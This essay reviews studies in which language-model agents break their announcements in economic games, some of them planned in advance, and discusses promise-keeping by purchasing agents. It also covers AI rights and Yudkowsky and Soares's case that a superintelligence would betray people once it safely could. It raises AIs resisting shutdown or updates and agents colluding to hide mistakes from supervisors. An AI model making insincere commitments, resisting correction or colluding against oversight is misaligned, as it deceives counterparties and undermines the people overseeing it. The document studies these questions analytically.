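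If B keeps its promise in a round it knows is the last, repeated play doesn't explain why, though enforcement or B's preferences might. If B keeps its promise when a breach would stay hidden, enforcement doesn't explain it either. Neither case separates the two accounts based on B's preferences, guilt and a dislike of breaking one's word. That takes an experiment like Vanberg's. If A releases B by saying "never mind" and B still goes to A's field, B may just have a habit of doing what it said it would.

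### Broken announcements in one-shot games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six single-round games. In one of them, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to the person who eats it and costs $8, and the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. If five diners all order the cheap dish, each gains $3. A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more in value and pays only $1.20 more, because the extra $6 is split five ways. If all five switch, each gains only $2.

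The researchers explained the rules to the model and told it to maximize its payout. They told it what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and the model chose in private. They tested every strategically distinct combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, and took the most common of five answers for each combination.

On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. The rate was lowest for Qwen3-30B, at 29.4 percent, and highest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 68.2 percent.

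An agent that ignored its own announcement would still match it sometimes, because the researchers assigned each possible announcement equally often. Such an agent would depart from its announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, for an average baseline of 66.7 percent. GPT-5-mini had almost exactly these rates in every game, so it seems to have chosen as if it had announced nothing. The repeated-play account predicts this behavior from a selfish agent, since a one-shot game has no later play. The overall average across models is only ten points below the baseline, which suggests that announcements constrained their choices a little.

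Qwen3-30B kept every announcement that the prompt attributed to it in the public goods game, where each player can put up to five tokens into a shared pool and always earns more by putting in none. An aversion to breaking its word could explain this, but Qwen may simply have repeated the number in the prompt, because in another game it usually kept its announcement even when changing it would have earned it more and hurt nobody.

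Shi and colleagues also sorted the departures by their effect on the model and the group, assuming that everyone else did as announced. Models made a departure 72.9 percent of the time when it could benefit the model without hurting the group, compared with 38.4 percent when it could benefit the model at the group's expense.

The lower figure is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. In the weakest-link game, every player's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player who has announced more effort than anyone else does best by dropping to the lowest level among the others, which hurts nobody. Dropping one step further would hurt the group but can still earn the player more than keeping its word. A purely selfish agent that stops at the others' lowest level therefore appears to have passed up a chance to gain at the group's expense. In the diner's dilemma and the public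 goods game, every profitable way of breaking a promise hurts the group, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took nearly every one.

Another model, GPT-5.1, then rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the reasoning behind each of 20,428 departures acknowledged the departure. For most models, most of the reasoning scored low. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly maximizing payoffs without reflection, rather than deceiving deliberately. However, the researchers had asked the models for only "brief reasoning", and a short answer can easily leave out the announcement.

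### Whether an assigned announcement is a promise

Promises are voluntary, but the models in this study didn't choose their announcements, and nobody accepted the announcements or did anything in return. In half of the diner's dilemma scenarios, the model had supposedly announced that it would order the expensive dish, which no other diner would want it to do.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities. They argue that a model that departs from an assigned announcement would probably depart from its own too. The students in Vanberg's experiment give some reason to doubt this, because they kept their own promises much more often than promises someone else had made to their partner. The study is good evidence that being told "you announced this" has little effect on a model trying to maximize its payout, but weak evidence about promises.

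### Private plans and public announcements

In a second study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn and, after hearing all of them, chose their actions privately. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and each agent saw its own ratings when planning the next round. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 conditions, 18 with five copies of the same model and 108 with mixed groups.

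The table shows how often agents in the single-model groups broke their announcements. The figures in parentheses are the share of those breaches in which the agent's announcement already differed from its private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol (a bar that is fun only if fewer than half go) | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
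| Fishing (the lake collapses if the total catch is too high) | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer's dilemma (everyone suffers if nobody volunteers) | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

The rates range from 0 to 98.6 percent, and each model's rate varies widely from game to game. So it makes little sense to rank these models by how honest they are in general.

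Claude kept every promise in a game where breaking one would have lowered its score. All five Claudes announced full effort and delivered it, earning 5 points each. If one had dropped to the next lower level of effort, it would have earned 4. The result therefore can't show whether Claude keeps its word when it would gain by breaking it.

In the conditions with the most breaches, the models had privately planned over 90 percent of them. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which in the volunteer's dilemma usually planned and announced the same action, then took a different one. It may have switched in response to other players' offers to volunteer. The researchers asked for the planned action and the planned announcement in separate questions, which may have suggested to the models that the two could differ. They also caution that a written plan may not reflect what produced the choice.

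The planned breaches show that models will make insincere announcements. Hume's farmer, by contrast, may sincerely intend to repay his neighbour's help and change his mind only after his own corn is harvested. The agents in these games all act at the same moment, so none has received anything when it decides. The games therefore give little evidence of whether a model that had promised sincerely would repay a partner who had gone first.

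### Broken announcements that hurt nobody

In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 and Llama broke their announcements at almost the same rate. The GPTs announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, so each earned 2.00 a round. The Llamas announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and they averaged 2.99, just below the 3.00 possible for a group that always cooperates. The Llamas' broken announcements did the other diners no harm, since their share of the bill was lower than the announcements implied. A break rate makes both models look almost completely dishonest because it measures only whether words and actions differed.

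Llama's breaches in El Farol were also harmless but wasteful. Nearly every Llama agent announced that it would go to the bar, then stayed at home and earned 0. Two of the five could have gone and earned 10 each without hurting the others.

A low break rate can be just as misleading. All the Claudes broke their announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma, and only 6 percent did in the second. They had mostly stopped lying about what they would order, but they were no more cooperative, since they still earned 2.00, the payoff when everyone orders the expensive dish.

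In the public goods game, both GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all of their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. Players earn 5 each when nobody contributes and 7.50 each when all five contribute everything. GPT's payoffs settled at about 5. Claude's rose from 5.00 to 6.07, and its average trust rating rose from 1.00 to 4.19. So by the end, the GPT players were honestly announcing that they would contribute almost nothing, while the Claude players were announcing some contributions and making them.

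We can't infer much about motives from either pattern. The agents could all see who had failed to do what they announced, so an agent that cared only about its own payoff might become honest because other agents had stopped believing it.

### When one agent takes announcements seriously

In groups that mix models, a breach can hurt an agent that relied on the announcement. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama that announced first among four GPTs earned an average of 0.82 a round, while each GPT earned 2.37. Among four Claudes, it earned 0.02, while each Claude earned 2.62. The gap was present in all ten rounds.

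Shi and colleagues attribute it to the models interpreting announcements differently. On their reading, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment that helps the group coordinate, so when the others announce the cheap dish, it orders that too. GPT and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk and order the expensive dish whatever anyone has announced. Llama then pays a fifth of a bill that includes four expensive dinners. When GPT and Claude play together, neither relies on the other's announcements and they earn the same amount.

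This is a danger for anyone who combines agents from different companies, since the game's rules don't specify whether "I'll order the cheap dish" binds the speaker. But a simpler explanation may be that Llama orders the cheap dish out of habit, whether or not it trusts anyone. In all-Llama groups, it ordered the cheap dish even though the others almost always announced the expensive one. In other groups, two Llamas among three Claudes again did much worse than the Claudes, but two Llamas among three GPTs earned 2.85 more per round than the GPTs did.

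The researchers could test the two explanations by fixing what the others announce and seeing whether Llama's order changes. They could also tell all the agents beforehand that announcements are binding, or that they aren't. Shi and colleagues suggest an experiment like this. The size of the problem depends on the game, and in the public goods game the gaps were at most 0.45.

### Cooperation in a known last round

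The published prompts for the ten-round games never give the number of rounds, so the models could not exploit knowing which round was last. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested a known ending in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but without promises. They called the two options L and R to make the models less likely to recognize the game. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

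When the researchers told the five models that the game would last at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 still cooperated in every round, although they could have gained 2 more points by defecting in the last one, with no possible consequence. GPT-5 defected only in the last round of each game.

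The theory that players meet obligations only because they expect to play again correctly predicts that GPT-5 would defect in the last round, but it doesn't explain why the other four models cooperated. Their cooperation doesn't show that they were honoring an obligation. They had made no promise, and they may have followed a familiar pattern of cooperation without considering that they could defect in the last round without retaliation.

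Other results from the same study support the idea of a fixed pattern. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times what it would do after each possible result of the previous round. Claude cooperated every time except when it had just cooperated and the other player had defected. It kept to this rule whether the game had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of ending after each round, and through nearly every increase in the gain from defecting. An agent that cooperated for the sake of future rewards should become less willing to cooperate as the game becomes more likely to end, and Gemini and GPT-5 did change in that direction.

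### Mechanisms and stated reasons

Most recent models don't cooperate at all in one-shot games without some outside arrangement. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such arrangements using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a version of the trust game. They told each model to maximize its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully.

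| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better-performing models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record and its past partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, showing only the partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate | 0.70 | 1.00 |
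| Contracts with enforced payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users switch to whichever models earn more. This switching drives out the few cooperators unless the game is repeated or the players have a mediator or contracts. In those cases, it drives out models that fail to take advantage of cooperation.

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and more detailed reputation records can all sustain full cooperation between selfish players, so the differences between them come from how well the models use them. Reputation systems should also work better when they record whom a partner refused to help, as Sugden's standing rule requires. Here the more detailed record scored slightly lower, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both scores.

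The contract and mediator results fit the enforcement account. The models proposed and voted on the terms, and one good proposal was often enough. But because the payments were enforced, these results don't show whether the models would keep a promise they could break. CT-Bench tests this more directly, since its models could also make pledges that nobody enforced.

Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to search the models' reasoning for 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. Reciprocity appeared occasionally when models played the same partner repeatedly, mostly in Claude and in Gemini with reasoning switched on. It didn't appear in the reputation games. Social norms and a dislike of unequal outcomes hardly ever appeared.

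There are two reasons not to fully accept the obvious interpretation that these models reciprocate strategically. First, a model that has just been told to maximize its own points may give that as its reason because it was the instruction. Second, some of the models' choices don't fit that reason. In the reputation games, they cooperated *more* when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what self-interest predicts. They also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet, which neither gratitude nor strategy easily explains.

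### One sentence in the instructions

Pal and colleagues found that adding a single sentence to the prompt can change how a model plays. Their basic prompt described the points but gave no goal. When they added "Maximize your own number of points," Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from cooperating to defecting almost every time. Llama still cooperated until the other player defected, and GPT-5 still cooperated some of the time. Telling the models to "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect almost every time.

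Both promise-breaking studies told the models that their goal was to maximize their payout, so the results don't show how often the same models would break an announcement without that instruction. The instruction is realistic, since a company might well tell its purchasing agent to get the best price. With it, the studies test whether a model treats a promise as a limit on how it follows an instruction, and most of these models did poorly.

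In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) told 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 that they had no loyalty to one another and no obligation to cooperate. Each agent produced one of three goods and needed the other two, and in any trade the second party could take the goods and deliver nothing in return. A mediator kept the market going better than the other arrangements they compared. When the researchers added agents whose prompts they had refined to disrupt the market, the most effective version lowered the honest agents' payoffs by 13.3 percent. The results are informative about mediators, but they don't show what the agents would otherwise have thought they owed one another, because the prompt had already told them they had no obligation to cooperate.

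In 2025, Steffen Backmann and colleagues rewrote the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game so that the action with the highest payoff was also plainly immoral, for example because it broke a contract or violated users' privacy. Models differed sharply in how often they acted morally, and more capable models weren't generally better. Their behavior also depended on the type of game and on whether the agent's survival was at stake. Giving up points to keep a contract is closer to honoring an obligation than any behavior in the other studies, but the model may be responding to the moral language in the prompt rather than to what it owes the other party.

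### Cases that these studies leave untested

Neither set of games tests whether a model keeps its own promise in a known last round. The one-shot games have no later rounds, but the models didn't make the announcements themselves. Pal and colleagues' games end at a known round and include no announcements. A proper test would let a model make its own promise to a partner who then goes first, tell the model that no further round will follow, and compare its behavior with that of a model that promised nothing.

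No study compared the same promise with and without an observer, so the results don't show whether agents that kept their promises did so to protect their reputation or because they disliked breaking their word. In the one-shot games, agents chose in private, but there was no later round in which anyone could react. In the ten-round games, everyone saw every breach.

No study has varied how much the other agents believed an announcement while keeping the announcement the same. The trust ratings come closest, but they rose and fell with the agents' own past behavior. The studies therefore haven't tested two explanations for keeping promises against each other: guilt about letting others down and an aversion to breaking one's word.

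None of the games let one agent release another from an announcement. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* studied release in group chats. A game with payoffs would add temptation, for example by letting a model gain from claiming a release that its partner never gave.

In the ten-round games, every agent stayed until the end and could respond to a breach, so the games don't show whether a model would repay an agent that can't retaliate. An experiment could test this by removing the wronged agent while the others play on. Hiding the repayment from the remaining agents would rule out the possibility that the model repays to protect its reputation with them.

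The contractualist column is harder to test by counting breaches, because it concerns what an agent owes. Researchers could ask a model what it owes in each case and see whether it acts on its answer. The newest model in these studies is Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger ones have since come out, so the rates are already out of date.

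## What an AI agent would need in order to honor an obligation

Suppose a bicycle maker uses an AI agent to buy parts. In January the firm needs brakes urgently, and a supplier ships them early at a loss of $600. In return, the agent promises to order 1,000 more brake sets in March at $10 each, which would earn the supplier a $2,000 profit. In February the firm replaces the model behind the agent with a newer one. The new model finds another seller who charges $9, so breaking the promise would save the firm $1,000.

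### Six requirements

The agent needs a record of the promise that names the supplier as well as the terms. If the January note reads only "buy 1,000 brake sets in March", the new model will buy them from the cheaper seller and treat the task as done.

The record also has to outlast the agent that wrote it. A language model can use a conversation only while the text is in its context, so a promise that exists only in January's chat is lost when the chat ends. If the firm runs ten copies of the agent, the supplier may get ten orders because every copy acts on the promise, or none because each copy leaves it to the others. A single entry in a shared ledger prevents both mistakes.

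Replacing the model raises the question of who the debtor is. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, a sample policy for AI companies, leaves open whether the relevant individual is a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), one instance with its own prompt, or a larger system of many instances. The bicycle maker can avoid this problem by being the debtor itself, just as it still owes what a human buyer agreed to after she retires. If an AI made a deal for itself, no firm would owe the debt. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden imagines a company telling an AI that one of its copies accepted payment in exchange for help from all of them, and asking it to help because it shares that copy's goals. Shared goals may make the payment attractive to the AI, but they don't show that one copy could commit the others.

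The bicycle maker is bound by the order only if its agent had authority to promise it. Suppose the firm had told the agent to commit no more than $5,000. If the supplier knew this, the firm isn't bound by a $10,000 order. If the firm had let the supplier believe that the agent could place orders of any size, ordinary agency law would usually hold the firm to the promise. Statutes in nearly every US state also treat an automated agent's contracts as those of whoever deployed it. Toomey (2026) objects in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts* that the law has no good reason to enforce language model output that is entirely disconnected from anyone's intent. This objection is persuasive if a glitch makes the agent order a million brake sets. But the firm set up the agent to buy brakes, so the January promise was close to what the firm intended.

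The new model then needs a reason to pay $10 when it could pay $9. A lawsuit might cost the supplier more than the $2,000 it could recover, and if nobody else hears about the breach, the firm's reputation won't suffer. An agent whose only goal is to minimize costs will buy from the other seller.

The agent also needs judgment, because placing a promised order would sometimes be a mistake. The firm is free if the supplier's sales manager writes that its factory is full and the firm may buy elsewhere, but it still owes the order if the cheaper seller writes that the supplier "won't mind". Larger models in the group-chat study dropped promises when anyone told them they could. A fire at the bicycle plant might also excuse the firm, but a lower price elsewhere doesn't, since the supplier wanted a promise partly to protect itself against lower prices.

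The agent also cannot assume that the supplier would have agreed to a release. The supplier would want at least $2,000 to give up the order, and the firm would save only $1,000. If the other seller charged $7.50, the firm would save $2,500 and could offer the supplier $2,250 to release it. Both would gain, but the agent should still make the offer and wait for an answer.

Finally, the supplier needs evidence in January that the March order will come. It risks $600 for a later profit of $2,000, so shipping early is worthwhile if the chance of the order is above 30 percent. The old model's good record may be weak evidence of how its replacement will behave. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes how trust could pass through an intermediary when two agents can't assess each other. For example, the supplier might rely on an auditor that both sides trust and that has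 tested the new model.

### Who owes the supplier what

If the January agent had authority and nobody has released the firm, the firm owes the supplier an order at $10. The new model has promised the supplier nothing, but its duty to the firm includes carrying out the firm's commitments. Neither the model nor the company that built it owes the supplier the order.

| What happened | What follows |
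|---|---|
| The firm lost the record during the update | The firm still owes the order |
| The supplier knew that the agent lacked authority | The firm owes no order, though it may owe something for the shipment it accepted |
| The supplier released the firm | The firm owes nothing |
| A manager tells the new model to buy from the cheaper seller | The firm breaks its promise and owes compensation; the model should warn the manager and must not mislead the supplier |

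The manager's instruction is the hardest case. An agent that placed the $10 order anyway would be spending the firm's money against the firm's wishes. A human employee would normally object and might refuse to take part, but wouldn't secretly place the order.

### Whether institutions are enough

One response to the problem of motive is to improve the institutions and disregard the agent's character. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, take this approach to AI systems in general. Their argument requires only that an AI respond to incentives, not that it be conscious. Corporations also pursue their own goals, and contract law lets people deal with them safely. Salib and Goldstein accept that close-knit neighbors can often settle disputes through informal norms, but argue that formal rules become vital as trade becomes more complex and involves strangers.

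An agent disposed to keep promises can also put its firm at a competitive disadvantage. A rival firm whose agent broke the March promise would have $1,000 more to spend. If firms keep switching to the agents that cost them least, agents that keep unenforced promises may disappear. In CoopEval's simulations, this kind of switching drove out the few cooperative models when nothing else supported cooperation.

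The case for dispositions is that enforcement always leaves gaps. The brake supplier has a valid claim, but it isn't worth taking to court. Salib and Goldstein give a more serious example. People and an AI could sign a contract not to destroy each other, but after a breach there might be no courts left and nobody to sue.

A reliable agent can also help a firm compete. Suppose the early shipment was worth $3,000 to the bicycle maker. If suppliers can tell which agents keep their word, a firm with a reliable agent gets the shipment and pays $1,000 extra in March, leaving it $2,000 ahead of a firm that suppliers turn away. If suppliers can't tell, the unreliable firm gets the shipment too and ends up $1,000 ahead of the reliable one. As in Gauthier's argument about visible dispositions, whether a motive to keep promises survives competition depends largely on how much evidence others have of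 it.

### Small trades between people and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein worry mainly about an advanced AI with goals that people don't share. Under present law, its owner may shut it down or reprogram it at will, which gives the AI a reason to resist. They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and the AI leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one side attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

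"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that giving the AI a right not to be shut down wouldn't reliably help. People would lose something by honoring that right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it later. The paper instead proposes rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then develop a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and an ordinary court could enforce a deal of that size. In the paper's model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

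This calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein think would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But discounting also limits the total value of the trades. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, the whole series is worth at most 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, daily trades meet this condition, but weekly trades don't, however long they continue. The argument therefore works only if trades are very frequent or more valuable than those in the model, though Salib and Goldstein do expect many billions of trades.

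Even with the trades, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would reassure the AI by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

The rights would also make the AI a possible debtor. An AI that owns nothing can't pay damages, and one that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little to fear from a penalty. Once it has property and contracts to lose, a court can fine it, and the law can attach duties to its rights. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, or to build up power by investing in weapons or political influence. They would also withhold the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to keep their activities private. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) makes a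 more general case for granting some rights and withholding others. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can separate. On that view, a society could make an AI answerable for its debts without giving it a vote.

Trade could continue even if AIs became better than people at every task. An AI might still pay people to maintain its computers if it could gain more by spending its own time on other work. But Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives would disappear for an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing, or that gained nothing from trading with them.

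### A bargain with a superintelligence

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that people can still shut down but that could become far more capable than any human. It promises that if people let it grow, it will later devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future they would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse, because the AI would have no reason to keep its word once it could safely break it.

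Fear of punishment would no longer give the AI a reason to keep its promises, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would value promise-keeping for its own sake. On the standard evolutionary account, a reputation for honesty brings benefits only in the distant future. Natural selection couldn't easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating instead. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI is unlikely to produce the same distaste. Even an AI trained to keep deals might acquire some strange related preference, which it could satisfy without doing what people meant by the deal.

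A weaker AI might make the promise sincerely and still fail to bind its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares cautiously compare the two to a four-year-old and the adult that child becomes. Few adults feel bound by what they promised at four. The purchasing agent avoided this difficulty because the firm was the debtor throughout, whereas here only the successor could keep the promise.

They also argue that the deal would fail even if some AIs could bind themselves, because people couldn't distinguish those AIs from ones that were lying or mistaken about their future selves. Programs can sometimes solve this problem. One called FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different, which the simplest programs in program equilibrium couldn't do. To use this method, people would have to work out how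 a superintelligence would make decisions before they had built it.

*Honorable AI* argues that an AI could honor an obligation without human emotions or a fear of punishment if it never lies and can reliably make itself into an agent that will do a particular thing. Suppose people offer such an AI half of the universe if it will protect them from other dangerous AIs and leave them the other half. The AI can answer only with a truthful yes or a truthful no. If it prefers the deal, it has a reason to commit itself, say yes and later do what it said.

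The reply weakens the claim that honor must be an accident of human evolution, since two fairly simple traits would be enough. *Honorable AI* also argues that these traits are much more likely to arise in a nonhuman mind than a full set of human values. But it concedes that most people probably wouldn't keep such a promise to aliens, that dishonest AIs would also say yes, and that nobody yet knows how to make an honorable AI. It suggests that finding out might take a century. So Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case against making this deal with present methods, but a weaker case that no AI could keep it.

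Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it could safely betray people. It would need to win without serious losses, and before people could destroy the resources it wanted. Until then, small trades could benefit both sides. Their argument is a reason to trade with less powerful AIs, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals. But it doesn't make a future superintelligence's promises any more reliable.

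### Promises that people make to AI systems

People could also break their word to AIs. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which AIs would be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people would pay them afterwards if checks showed that they had complied. An AI would have good reasons to doubt the offer. Its developer largely controls what it sees and routinely tests it in invented situations, and no law protects it from fraud. If someone offers it payment for evidence that its goals differ from its developer's, it may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test and the payment isn't real.

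Finnveden proposes three remedies. Companies should avoid deceiving AIs in situations where an honest deal would be valuable, such as an offer to pay them for revealing their goals. They should also choose a string of text and never lie to an AI in any context where they have used it. Finally, if an AI is harmed by helping people, they should compensate it, especially if someone had deceived it. Companies could continue most of their other tests, including ones that use false information to see whether a model would seize power.

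Forethought drafted a company policy based on these ideas. A pair of tags would mark statements the company vouches for, and software would remove the tags from anything outside users typed. A compliance officer would review every use of the tags each quarter and publish a report. False statements could appear between the tags only in the text a model first learns from and in tests of models that the company had trained not to trust the tags.

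The promise of compensation is much weaker. The draft states only a broad intention to pay if this wouldn't significantly harm the company's other interests, with details still to be worked out. It does commit the company to saving the weights of deployed models, and the prompts from situations in which it deceived them, so that it can later identify and pay the models it owes. This reverses the brake supplier's problem, because the AI is now the creditor and its claim has to survive a model update.

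Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to break its promises, but they still think people should keep theirs. In 2024, some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 to get more thorough answers, which sometimes worked, but they never intended to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think ChatGPT probably isn't sentient, but they still consider this wrong because they believe people owe fair dealing to anything that can make a deal.

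Keeping a deal doesn't make its terms fair. A company that can delete an AI has most of the bargaining power between them, and a superintelligence would later have most of it. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, recommend changing Levine and colleagues' contractualist theory so that it centers on impartial deliberation. They want to use the theory to find principles for AI systems to follow, rather than to set the terms of trade with those systems. But the change matters for trade too, because impartial parties wouldn't give better terms to whichever side could destroy the other.

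### What OpenAI's rules imply for the supplier

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version dates from October 29, 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the changes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values behind it as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Several of these affect the brake supplier, though keeping promises to third parties is not among them.

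Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. A "chain of command" settles which instructions apply when they conflict. The supplier isn't part of this chain, and its claim to the March order isn't an instruction. Honesty requires the model to be truthful about what it knows and does, so once the firm has decided to buy elsewhere, the model shouldn't tell the supplier that an order is coming. Care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which arguably include placing an order the firm has promised.

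If nobody at the firm has mentioned the cheaper seller, these values seem to favor keeping the promise. But if a manager wants the lower price, faithfulness and care conflict, and the list of values doesn't settle which should take priority. The Spec's new examples may not help either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of them don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once.

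### When keeping a promise does harm

An agent that kept every promise would be easy to exploit. A dishonest seller could trick it into promising to buy 10,000 brake sets, or threaten to leak the firm's data unless it promised. *Honorable AI* raises a similar worry about kidnappers who force someone at gunpoint to promise them half of all future earnings. It suggests deciding in advance which kinds of deal to accept and refusing unfair ones, so that nobody gains by making threats. The agent would have to recognize a threat, as Hume did when he distinguished the robber from the surgeon.

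Reliable agents could also make price-fixing easier. Suppose two sellers each make brake sets for $8, and competition keeps the price at $9. Each sells 1,000 sets and earns $1,000. If their agents promise each other to charge $12 and sales don't fall, each earns $4,000. A seller who secretly charged $11.90 could take all 2,000 sales and earn $7,800. This temptation to undercut is one reason cartels break down, since courts refuse to enforce such agreements. Two agents disposed to honor every promise would keep the agreement without a court, and customers would pay the higher price. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that the ability to make credible commitments also makes threats more effective.

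Some promises would conflict with what an agent already owes its user. A shopping assistant might promise a store to recommend its goods in exchange for a discount, although the user wants impartial advice. The user never authorized the assistant to give up its impartiality, so the promise shouldn't bind it. If the store didn't know the assistant lacked this authority, the user or the firm that deployed the assistant may have to return the discount.

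Promises could also interfere with human correction. Suppose the January agent had promised to place the March order *itself*. If it treated this promise as excluding competing reasons, it would have a reason to resist the February update. Two agents might also promise not to report each other's mistakes to their human supervisors. A developer can reduce this danger by making every promise conditional on people's freedom to stop, correct or replace the agent, and by training agents to refuse promises that would hide anything from their supervisors. The bicycle maker can then replace its agent in February, and the supplier's claim remains in the firm's ledger.
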